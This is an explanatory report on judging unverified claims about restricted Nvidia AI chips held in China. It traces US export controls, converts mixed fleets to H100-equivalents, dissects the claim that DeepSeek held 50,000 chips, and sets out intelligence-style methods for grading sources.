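# Unverified reports of restricted AI chip stockpiles and how to assess them

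## What a restricted chip stockpile is and why it is hard to count

A restricted chip stockpile is a supply of AI processors that a company holds even though the United States required a licence to export them to its country. The phrase nearly always refers to chips in China, and the chips nearly always come from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Since the first US controls in 2022, officials, executives and journalists have said that Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, hold thousands or tens of thousands of these chips. Outsiders have rarely confirmed these figures, but people in Washington have used them to argue for both tighter and looser controls.

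### Accelerators, and why their number matters

The chips are accelerators, which most people call AI chips or GPUs (graphics processing units, a name from their first use in computer games). ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that they perform a huge number of calculations at once. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of calculations that can run in parallel. Few companies can manufacture the chips, and the fast memory they need is in short supply.

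Developers measure the computing used in training in chip-hours, one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. That run would take about 58 days with 2,000 chips, or under 12 days with 10,000 if the extra chips lost no time waiting for one another. Allen pointed out in *DeepSeek*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, that the figure leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and the work of answering users, all of which also require chips. A developer who is short of chips tries fewer ideas, trains smaller models or waits longer, and afterwards serves fewer people or allows the model less computing per question. Clever engineering can get considerably more out of the same chips, so a chip count is only a rough guide to what a developer can build.

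Nvidia releases its accelerators in generations. The Hopper generation began with the H100 in 2022. It also includes the H200 of 2024, which has the same processing core with more and faster memory, and the H800 and H20, which Nvidia slowed down for Chinese buyers. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell chips with an Nvidia general-purpose processor.

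An H200 and an H20 each count as one Hopper chip in a headline. Yet the H200 is almost six times as powerful, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by a Washington think tank. Analysts therefore convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. They multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's processing speed relative to an H100, then add up the results. Suppose a developer has 15,000 Hopper chips, of which 3,000 are H200s and 12,000 are H20s. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the H200s count in full, and the H20s count for about a sixth each:

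3,000 × 1 + 12,000 × 1/6 = 5,000 H100e

Had all 15,000 been H200s, the same headline would have meant three times the computing power.

The conversion to H100e depends on which measure of performance is used. Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while Hopper chips need at least 8 bits. A B300 runs three times as fast in the 4-bit format as in the 8-bit one, so its value in H100e triples if the developer can use 4-bit arithmetic. As of late 2025, IFP thought most training did not use it. When chips are serving users, the usual bottleneck is memory speed. The H200 has faster memory than the H100, but H100e counts them as equal and so understates the H200's value for serving users.

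### Which chips could lawfully reach China, and when

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted China's purchases of high-end chips in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). A chip needed a licence if it passed both a threshold for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. This blocked unlicensed sales of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China.

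Allen, citing unnamed government sources, writes that officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017 and assumed Nvidia would need years to design one that fell under one of the thresholds. Nvidia instead modified finished A100s, which was quicker. Its chips have built-in redundancy to cope with manufacturing defects, and the company blew fuses to cut the A100s' data-exchange speed without reducing their processing power. Nvidia could legally sell the modified chip in China as the A800, and the H800 was the equivalent version of the H100.

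Former officials told Allen that the government had understood its mistake by December 2022, but it did not correct the mistake until October 2023. In those twelve months, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion across all its products. No precise figure for the A800 and H800 is available, so even the large lawful stock of capable chips in China has no public count.

The correction came on 17 October 2023, and in a filing that day Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the chips that now needed a licence. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it applied to the main data-centre chips immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). A claim that a developer bought H800s "in late 2023" could therefore refer to a purchase made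 before or after the licence requirement took effect.

Nvidia then made the H20, a Hopper chip slow enough to comply with the new limits, and sold it in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began requiring one. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if it gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Late that month, Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had not yet published a regulation codifying this and that Nvidia had booked no H20 sales to China in its latest quarter. By December Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to steer buyers towards domestic chips.

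That same month President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the far stronger H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A BIS rule of January 2026 let exporters apply for licences case by case, and the US later approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. After that, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more companies were getting licences but deliveries were still negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first batches in August, under Chinese import licences that are also granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer's US allowance is thought to be 100,000 chips, but that most of them must stay outside the mainland.

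As of early December 2026, US law allows H200 exports under licence, but Nvidia has stopped exporting them. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason. In November, Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

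Blackwell has had no such opening. The October 2023 rule covered future Nvidia chips above its thresholds, so Blackwell needed a licence before it went on sale. In late 2025 the administration declined to allow even a reduced version, the B30A, to be sold to China. Congress is now close to making the ban law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China to the annual defence bill.

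### Four things that reports run together

A claim that a Chinese developer "has 20,000 Nvidia chips" may refer to any of four situations, which differ in whether anyone broke the law and whether the developer has the chips at all.

A company that holds restricted chips may have bought them before the ban. An H800 delivered in the summer of 2023 was a lawful purchase, and its owner can still use it. Calling it a banned chip is accurate for the model but wrongly implies that the purchase was illegal.

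It may have bought smuggled chips, meaning chips diverted from their declared buyer or destination. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. Prices are also evidence of this trade, though they are little guide to its size. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, cites an unnamed person who said that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips by the end of October.

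A developer may also own none of the chips and rent them in a data centre abroad. The controls largely did not cover such remote access until November 2026, when a US rule restricted the supply of advanced chips to foreign data centres with Chinese customers, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes. Rented chips are not part of a developer's holdings, but they can train the same model. The H200 allowances complicate this distinction, since a Chinese company can now own chips under a US licence but have to keep them outside the mainland.

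The last possibility is that the chips are on order. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to cross. Several large internet companies had actually obtained only about 10,000 each, so counting the Hong Kong chips as Chinese holdings would greatly overstate those holdings. The 600,000 figure also doesn't fit easily with Nvidia's sales. If the company's $2.4 billion of licensed sales that quarter had paid for all the chips, each would have cost $4,000. A year earlier, before prices tripled, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in mainland China, or about $35,000 per chip. Nvidia may have booked most of the sales in other quarters or not yet booked them, or the count may be wrong.

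Knowing the exact model of chip removes some of the possibilities:

| Chip | Could Nvidia export it to China without a licence? | What one in a mainland data centre implies |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Never | Diversion, if it arrived before 2026 |
| A800, H800 | Until 23 October 2023 | Nothing unlawful, if it arrived by then |
| H20 | Until April 2025 | Nothing unlawful, if it arrived by then or under a later licence |
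| H200 | Never; licences case by case since January 2026 | Depends on whether the seller had a licence |
| B200, B300, GB200, GB300 | Never | Diversion |

Reports that speak only of "Nvidia chips" or "Hopper chips" make this step impossible.

### Why outsiders cannot simply count

A developer knows which chips it has but has good reason not to disclose them. Allen observed that if DeepSeek admitted to training on H100s, it would be confessing to activity that is illegal under US law. A denial is therefore weak evidence, since a company would deny having H100s whether it had none or 10,000. Beijing's pressure to use domestic chips probably gives Chinese developers another reason to keep quiet, even about hardware they bought lawfully.

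AI developers also commonly don't disclose which chips they use. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models, as of early May 2026, on Hugging Face, the main public library of open AI models. Software searched each model's description page, code repository and any linked paper for signs of particular chip makers, such as a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a language model judged the unclear cases. For more than 40% of the models, the search found no sign of the hardware used to train them. Closed models are no better documented. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI systems, lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in it.

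That 40% is a base rate for missing hardware information, not a measure of concealment. The audit covered developers everywhere, most of whom face no export rule and did not think their hardware worth recording. When two models in five come with no hardware information, a Chinese developer's silence is weak evidence of anything. The models that do have some trace of their hardware are not much more help in assessing a stockpile. Ríos and colleagues found signs of Nvidia in 1,581 of 3,876 models, but a mention of CUDA fits a lawful H20 as well as a smuggled H100, and does not show how many chips there were or who owned them.

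Nvidia knows how many chips it makes and sells, but its first customers are often server manufacturers and cloud companies, and after a machine has changed hands a couple of times Nvidia has no routine way of learning where it is. The Chip Security Act, another of the measures bound for the defence bill, is meant to address this by making the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips must adopt software that can track processors for US audits, Faisal reports. These measures will do little to help locate a server that smugglers took into China in 2024, because its owner has no reason to install tracking software, and published totals for smuggled chips remain estimates.

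Governments presumably have more information, from customs files, informants and intercepted messages. They publish little of it because doing so could expose the source or spoil a prosecution. The public tends to get a number from an unnamed official, with no way to check it.

Chips can be hard to count even when they are held legally. The 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong were apparently there under US licences. That many chips in one city would fill several of the world's largest data centres, yet the figure comes from two unnamed people. Reuters asked Nvidia, the Hong Kong government, two Chinese government bodies and four Chinese technology companies for comment, and none replied.

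## Establishing what a claim says: DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

The headline "DeepSeek has 50,000 banned Nvidia chips" is too vague to check, because the chips might be lawfully bought, smuggled, rented or still on order, and DeepSeek might share them with another company. The first step in assessing such a claim is to restate it precisely enough that evidence could prove it false. The 50,000 figure is the best-known claim of this kind, and people who repeated it in early 2025 often meant different things by it.

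### Eight questions

The chip model comes first because many of the other answers depend on it. The speaker's evidence comes last because there is little point in asking how someone knows something before it is clear what they are claiming.

1. Which chip model? The answer fixes each chip's computing power and the licence rules that applied to it.
2. How many? "About 50,000" can turn out to be wrong. "Upwards of 50,000" has no ceiling, and "large volumes" fits almost any number. A mixed fleet needs a separate figure for each model.
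3. Does the developer hold the chips or merely reach them? "Has", "uses", "has access to" and "has ordered" are four different claims.
4. Which legal entity holds them? The owner may be a parent company, a sister firm, a cloud provider or a shell company.
5. At what date? A claim needs a date for the count, and each batch of chips needs a delivery date, because the licence rules changed several times.
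6. In what place? An H100 in Hangzhou points to smuggling, while one that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia in 2025 probably broke no US rule. Allen notes that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries could not lawfully buy H100s either, so a location abroad only helps if somebody else owns the chips.
7. How did the developer acquire them? It may have bought them lawfully, bought them under a licence, rented them or paid a smuggler.
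8. How does the speaker know? Someone who has seen the machines is in a different position from someone who has inferred them from the quality of a model, or read about them in another person's post.

Few public claims answer more than three or four of these questions. The rest should be left blank, because people are tempted to assume the most familiar answer, which is probably how a claim about 50,000 chips of several kinds became a claim about 50,000 H100s.

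### Where the number came from

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. Liang Wenfeng, who runs both, set up DeepSeek in mid-2023. At that point, the two companies had only one publicly known large stock of chips, which belonged to High-Flyer. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a Chinese magazine profile, described a supercomputer called Firefly II with about 10,000 A100s. High-Flyer had invested in them in 2021, before any export controls applied to them. In December 2024, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

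The earliest statements of the 50,000 figure that can be found date from late 2024 and trace back to one person, Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery quotes a November 2024 post by Patel saying that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Around the same time, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translation of journalist Lily Yu's interview with Liang. ChinaTalk's introduction gave upwards of 50,000 Hopper chips as Patel's "best guess" and mentioned that DeepSeek had access to High-Flyer's computers.

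The introduction also overstated the difference by calling this orders of magnitude more computing power than the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek admitted to. An H100 calculates roughly three times as fast as an A100, so even if all 50,000 chips had been H100s, the total would have been about 16 times as much.

In its original form, the claim was a guess. It specified a chip generation but no model, gave a minimum but no maximum, and did not include how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Taken literally, it could be true even if DeepSeek had never broken a rule, since Nvidia had lawfully sold both the H800 and the H20 in China.

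The version most people heard came from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," Wang told CNBC in January 2025, adding that DeepSeek could not talk about them because they breached US export controls. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) reports the remark and Elon Musk's one-word reply to a clip of it, "Obviously".

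Wang added two claims to Patel's guess, that the chips were H100s and that DeepSeek had acquired them illegally. The accusation of illegality depends on the chips being H100s, which Nvidia could never lawfully sell in China without a licence. Wang did not give a source. Thompson guessed that it was Patel's post, in which case Wang named the H100 by mistake. No separate source has surfaced.

Musk's reply is even harder to interpret. Wang had used the word "obviously" in the same remark, when explaining why DeepSeek kept quiet. Musk may have been agreeing with that explanation, the number, the chip model or the general suspicion. His reply contained no information about chips, but it brought Wang's remark to a very large audience.

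### What the 50,000 was made of

In *DeepSeek Debates*, published by SemiAnalysis on 31 January 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". They estimated that these included about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, and said that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s.

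This answers several of the eight questions. The count is for early 2025. DeepSeek and High-Flyer share the chips, which are in more than one location, and use them for trading, research, training models and answering users. Anyone who says that "DeepSeek has 50,000 chips" is therefore crediting the AI developer with chips that High-Flyer, a hedge fund, may own and may be using to trade shares.

It is less clear whether the two companies already had the remaining 30,000 chips. Allen's account of the estimate lists 30,000 H20s as part of their computing infrastructure. It also lists 10,000 A100s, but these are from an older generation and don't count toward the 50,000. Patel and colleagues, however, mentioned H20s on order. If some of the 30,000 had yet to arrive, the two companies held fewer than 50,000 Hoppers that day, and the licence requirement of April 2025 may have blocked delivery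 of the rest.

People in the Chinese industry offered a much lower count. On 26 January the investment firm Shixiang held a closed-door discussion among dozens of AI researchers and investors. *DeepSeek: The View from China* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates a summary of it, which dismisses Wang's number as "definitely not reality" and puts DeepSeek's stock at 10,000 old A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s from before the ban. The summary cites public information, asserts that DeepSeek takes compliance seriously and has bought no prohibited chips, and concludes that it must therefore have few. This is circular as a reply to an accusation of smuggling, because the conclusion depends on assuming that DeepSeek smuggled none.

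How many of these chips were restricted depends on how the claim is read and on the date. The table assumes that every H800 arrived by 23 October 2023 and every H20 before April 2025.

| Claim | Chips | Needed a licence when delivered | Of a model that needed one in January 2025 | Of a model that needed one in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, with the H20 count from Allen | 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
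| Shixiang discussion | 10,000 A100s, 3,000 H800s | 0 | 13,000 | 13,000 |

In the SemiAnalysis reading, the restricted total rises from 10,000 to 50,000 without any chips changing hands. By May 2025, a journalist who accepted the estimate could have accurately written that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 chips of kinds that Nvidia could not sell to China without a licence. Most readers would have taken this to mean 50,000 smuggled chips. The column for the date of delivery is the relevant one for judging whether anyone broke the law.

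The two versions also differ in computing power. With the H800s counted in full and the H20s at a sixth, the SemiAnalysis mix comes to:

10,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 1 + 30,000 × 1/6 = 25,000 H100e

That is half of what Wang's version implies. The H100s are a fifth of the chips in this mix but provide two fifths of its computing power, so whether they exist matters more than their number suggests.

Correcting Wang's claim does not clear DeepSeek, either. If SemiAnalysis was right, the two companies had around 10,000 H100s, and buying that many would have been a large breach of the controls. People who learn that the claim of 50,000 H100s was wrong can easily conclude that the whole allegation was baseless.

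### How "Hopper" became "H100"

The substitution is easy to make because the H100 is the best-known Hopper chip, and Patel and colleagues describe the H800 and H20 as variations of it. Dropping "equivalents" from "H100-equivalents" would also turn a quantity of computing power into a count of H100s. Wang's number still wouldn't match, though, because the SemiAnalysis mix converts to 25,000 H100-equivalents. Even careful writers confuse chip names. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025) calls the H200 a Blackwell chip, when it is a Hopper.

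News reports also changed words other than the chip's name. Wang had presented the claim as his understanding, but The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that he had "confirmed" DeepSeek's use of the banned chips. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* correctly kept "Hopper", but changed the access that SemiAnalysis had described into "a fleet" that the company behind DeepSeek "has". Together, these small changes turn an analyst's guess about chips that two companies could use into a confirmed stockpile belonging to one of them.

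After V3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that outsiders did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips. ChinaTalk published his comment alongside an essay by Kevin Xu, who stated flatly that DeepSeek ran its own data centres and installed its own servers. Patel and colleagues agree with Xu "for the most part". A company can also own some machines and rent more when it needs them.

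DeepSeek's own figure of 2,048 H800s covered only the cluster used to train one model, but many people in the January 2025 debate treated it as a rival estimate of all the company's chips. Patel and colleagues observe that all AI developers have many more chips than they use for a single training run. So DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, as it wrote, and also had access to 50,000 Hoppers.

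The same distinction limits what V3's design can show. Thompson argued that DeepSeek's engineers had worked extraordinarily hard to get around slow connections between chips, the H800's particular weakness, and that this effort made sense only for a developer restricted to H800s. Allen accepts this as strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s for V3, but points out that it does not prove the company's other computers contained only H800s. Allen also mentions Chinese press reports that DeepSeek trained its next model, R1, on H100s.

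### What has come out since

In April 2025, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* reported no technical evidence that DeepSeek had got around the controls. The university's researchers could not confirm the reported 2,048 H800s either, but they calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on that hardware. The finding concerns how DeepSeek trained a model. Even a large stock of H100s would leave no trace in V3 if the chips were used for other work, so we can infer little about the company's total holdings from the lack of technical evidence.

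The first reporting from people who apparently had direct knowledge came two months later. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a syndicated Reuters report of June 2025, contains two separate claims about H100s.

One is from an unnamed senior official at the US State Department, who said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s but gave no number. The official also said that DeepSeek had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls and was seeking remote access to data centres there, but declined to say whether it had succeeded in evading them. "Access" may have meant rented chips, since renting was mostly legal at the time for a Chinese company that was not on a US blacklist. It may also have meant smuggled chips, and the official was unwilling to say so.

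The other, more specific claim comes from three people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that DeepSeek had procured H100s after the US banned their sale to China, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number. This is the best public evidence both that DeepSeek had some H100s and that Wang's figure was wrong. It does not contradict SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000, which is arguably far smaller than 50,000, but it is also consistent with a number as low as 500.

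Nvidia disagreed. "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100," a spokesman told Reuters. The company did not describe the review. Its statement covers only the chips DeepSeek used, presumably to train its models, so DeepSeek could still have owned H100s that it used for something else. Nvidia may have been well placed to know what DeepSeek used. The chairman of a US House committee wrote that Nvidia's own documents showed it had given DeepSeek extensive technical help (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*), and engineers who help a customer tune its models generally learn what hardware it runs them on. That help also gave Nvidia a reason to want the hardware to be lawful.

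DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips, and its later public statements have been thin. When it released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said that it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, notes that Reuters later reported some use of Ascend chips in V4's training, but that Huawei did not specify the stage. It could have been the long initial run or the cheaper work that follows it. (A US official's allegation that DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwell chips, which TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026) summarises, concerns different chips and a later date.)

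The fullest account of DeepSeek's hardware comes from minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, which leaked online in July 2026. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that according to the minutes, DeepSeek's computing resources were equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia "H-series" chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg had not verified the version that circulated online. But Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of the comments. This suggests that the meeting took place and that at least some of the leak was roughly accurate.

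If the figure is right, it is hard to reconcile with any of the estimates. With most of the 20,000 newly delivered, DeepSeek would have had fewer than 10,000 H-series equivalents in the spring of 2026. More than a year earlier, SemiAnalysis had estimated a mix of chips equivalent to 25,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis may have guessed too high, or Liang may have left out the chips that High-Flyer owns. Liang was also telling investors that a shortage of computing power explained DeepSeek's gap with its American rivals, and a low number supported that explanation. Even so, a stock of 50,000 H100s is unlikely, because at least four fifths of them would have to be missing from DeepSeek's accounts.

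The eight questions apply to the leaked figure as much as to Wang's. "H-series" may mean the H100 or the far weaker H20. "Equivalent to" may cover chips that Nvidia did not make. According to the transcript that Cunningham examined, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators, which Liang equated to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. A Blackwell chip does 8-bit arithmetic a little over twice as fast as an H100, so at Liang's rate the Huawei chips would equal about 9,000 H100e. If the 20,000 includes them, nearly half of it is Chinese hardware that no US rule stopped DeepSeek from buying. Cunningham finds the four-to-one rate reasonable only for serving users; for training the largest models, the ratio is more like eight or ten to one.

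One remark in the minutes bears on smuggling. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang said other Chinese internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If Liang said this, it undercuts the Shixiang group's confidence in DeepSeek's compliance. But the phrase is translated from an unconfirmed document and gives no chip model or quantity beyond "some". It also describes 2026, so it does not show whether DeepSeek had H100s in January 2025.

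| Question | Established | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip model | High-Flyer had A100s; DeepSeek used H800s | Whether DeepSeek also had H100s: three Reuters sources said yes, while Nvidia said it used H800s, "not H100" | Which chip "H-series" refers to in the leaked minutes |
| Number | About 10,000 A100s | Total Hoppers in early 2025: a few thousand or around 50,000 | The number of H100s, if any |
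| Held or reachable | DeepSeek ran at least some of its own servers | Whether the official's "large volumes" of H100s were owned or rented | The share of its computing that DeepSeek rented |
| Legal entity | DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared chips | | Which of the two owned which chips |
| Date | The A100 investment came before the controls | | When the H800s and any H100s arrived |
| Place | | Whether DeepSeek used data centres in Southeast Asia | Where any H100s were |
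| Acquisition | Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 and H20 in China for a time | Whether DeepSeek evaded the controls | Which sellers or shell companies took part, if it did |
| Means of knowing | Patel's guess of 50,000 Hoppers came before Wang's remark about H100s | Whether Wang was repeating Patel | What evidence Patel's guess rested on |

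## Grading the source

Most people who make public claims about restricted chips do not explain how they know. Intelligence analysts deal with such claims constantly, and they grade the person and the statement separately, because a statement can be false even when it comes from a careful, honest person, or true when it comes from a habitual liar.

### Separating the speaker from the statement

Analysts usually grade sources with the Admiralty scale, named after British naval intelligence. In NATO's version, set out in the intelligence procedures manual *AJP-2.1*, an analyst gives each source a letter for reliability and each piece of information a number for credibility. Probably true information from a usually reliable source gets a B2.

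| Letter | How reliable the source is | Number | How credible the statement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fully reliable | 1 | Fully credible |
| B | Reliable most of the time | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Reasonably reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Not reliable at all | 5 | Unlikely to be true |
| F | No basis for judging | 6 | No basis for judging |

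Analysts must choose the letter and the number independently, so that trust in a source doesn't inflate the grade of what it reports. They should also consider whether the source had access to the information.

Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces an older version of the standard, from 2003, that gives clearer tests for each grade. A 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", and an analyst could give it only when certain that the new report had a different origin from the existing ones. Otherwise, the best possible grade was a 2. A 3 required only that the report fit what was already known of the target's behaviour, while a report that tended to conflict with that behaviour got a 4. An F meant only that nobody had used the source before.

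A grade of 3, "possibly true", is easy to get. Once people suspect a company of smuggling, almost any new smuggling story about it will fit the pattern, including an invented one. Most unnamed sources in news stories get an F from the reader, who cannot look up their record.

US intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. Analysts describe in words, rather than with letter grades, what affects a source's quality, such as its access, expertise, motives and possible bias, the age of its information and the chance that someone is deceiving it. They must also separate the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments.

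ICD 203 ties probability words to numbers. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "unlikely" 20–45%. NATO's manual sets different ranges, with "likely" at 60–90% and "even chance" at 40–60%, so readers need to know which standard a report uses. ODNI also forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but should have low confidence in a 50% estimate for a smuggling claim after reading one anonymous story, because the next document could change that estimate a lot.

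Graders also disagree with one another. *Better Together* tested the ICD 203 criteria by having fifteen people rate 64 analytical reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable even after training, and the study recommends using at least three raters. Rating a whole report is harder than grading one source, but a single person's B3 grade is still probably no more than an informed opinion.

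### What each kind of source can observe

Company executives who speak on the record know their own business and hear a lot of industry gossip. Alexandr Wang, who claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, had no evident access to its machines. A high figure suited the American industry, because it suggested that DeepSeek owed its success to banned hardware rather than better engineering. Named speakers risk embarrassment if they are wrong, though Wang reduced that risk by saying "my understanding". Executives risk much more when they describe their own sales to investors, because US securities law penalises those who knowingly mislead investors. Colette Kress's statement that Nvidia had stopped shipping Hoppers to China therefore deserves more trust than Wang's remark on television.

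Unnamed officials may know more than anyone else outside the developer, because they can see secret intelligence. But a reader cannot tell whether a particular official studied it or heard a summary of it in a meeting. A high figure helps officials who want tighter controls and, less obviously, those who want to sell more chips, since they can argue that the controls are failing anyway. A low figure helps those responsible for enforcement. An unnamed official faces little public embarrassment for being wrong, whereas the White House would face more if a statement in its own name, like the one about Moonshot AI, turned out to be wrong.

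Nvidia knows about its direct sales, its customers' requests for technical help and any tips it receives, but it often loses track of a server after it is resold. It benefits from low estimates of smuggling because each smuggling story strengthens the case for restricting its sales. But a false denial could get it into trouble with regulators and shareholders. Nvidia therefore has a reason to issue statements that are true but narrow, so their exact wording matters.

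The accused developer knows which chips it has, but its denials are weak evidence. An admission is much stronger evidence because it could lead to US sanctions and expose suppliers to prosecution. Liang Wenfeng's reported remark about "noncompliant chips" would therefore be important if someone authenticated the leaked minutes. Whether a developer has reason to understate or overstate its number of chips depends on the audience. A low count makes its engineers look more skilled and supports a request for money, while a high count may reassure customers that it can meet demand.

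A rival laboratory can examine a competitor's published models and see how the competitor's staff use the rival's services. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means using their models to help train its own. Their records could plausibly contain evidence of this, but not of what chips DeepSeek has. A high stockpile estimate helps an American laboratory argue for controls that would slow its competitors, but the laboratory loses credibility with regulators if the estimate is wrong. Laboratories are not always motivated only by money. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that the company had stopped serving firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions, and it presumably lost customers as a result.

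Investigative reporters seldom see the chips, but they can question insiders, compare their accounts and ask for documents. An exclusive story with a large number in it attracts readers, but a mistake can lead to a correction, a lawsuit or the loss of sources. Readers know less than the reporter about why the insiders talked. An insider might be a disgruntled employee or a competing chip dealer.

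Indictments are usually more specific, because prosecutors can compel companies to produce invoices and shipping records. Alleyne (2025), in *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek*, mentions a US case involving more than $160 million of H100s and H200s. A large figure makes a case look important, but prosecutors must be ready to defend it in court. Until there is a guilty plea or a verdict, an indictment remains an allegation. It also covers only what one group of defendants allegedly shipped, and it may not identify the company that ended up with the chips.

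Research institutes mostly work from public information, such as sales figures and published models. A definite number brings them attention, and their funders or policy aims may bias their estimates. If they publish their method, others can find the mistakes, and a bad estimate damages their reputation. People who use their work tend to leave out its caveats. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the US government, uses Epoch AI's estimates in its main text to argue that controls have "seemingly slowed" Chinese laboratories. A footnote discloses that Epoch had called its analysis of one of the models "speculative".

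### The lobsters and the baby bump

That submission led to a public quarrel in which both sides had money at stake and both got something wrong. Anthropic was defending the Diffusion Rule, a late Biden administration regulation that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy without a licence. In its post about the submission, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the company warned that smugglers had got around export controls by hiding processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packing GPUs with live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales", as Nolan (2025) reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*, and a spokesperson ridiculed the idea that anyone could smuggle "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" this way.

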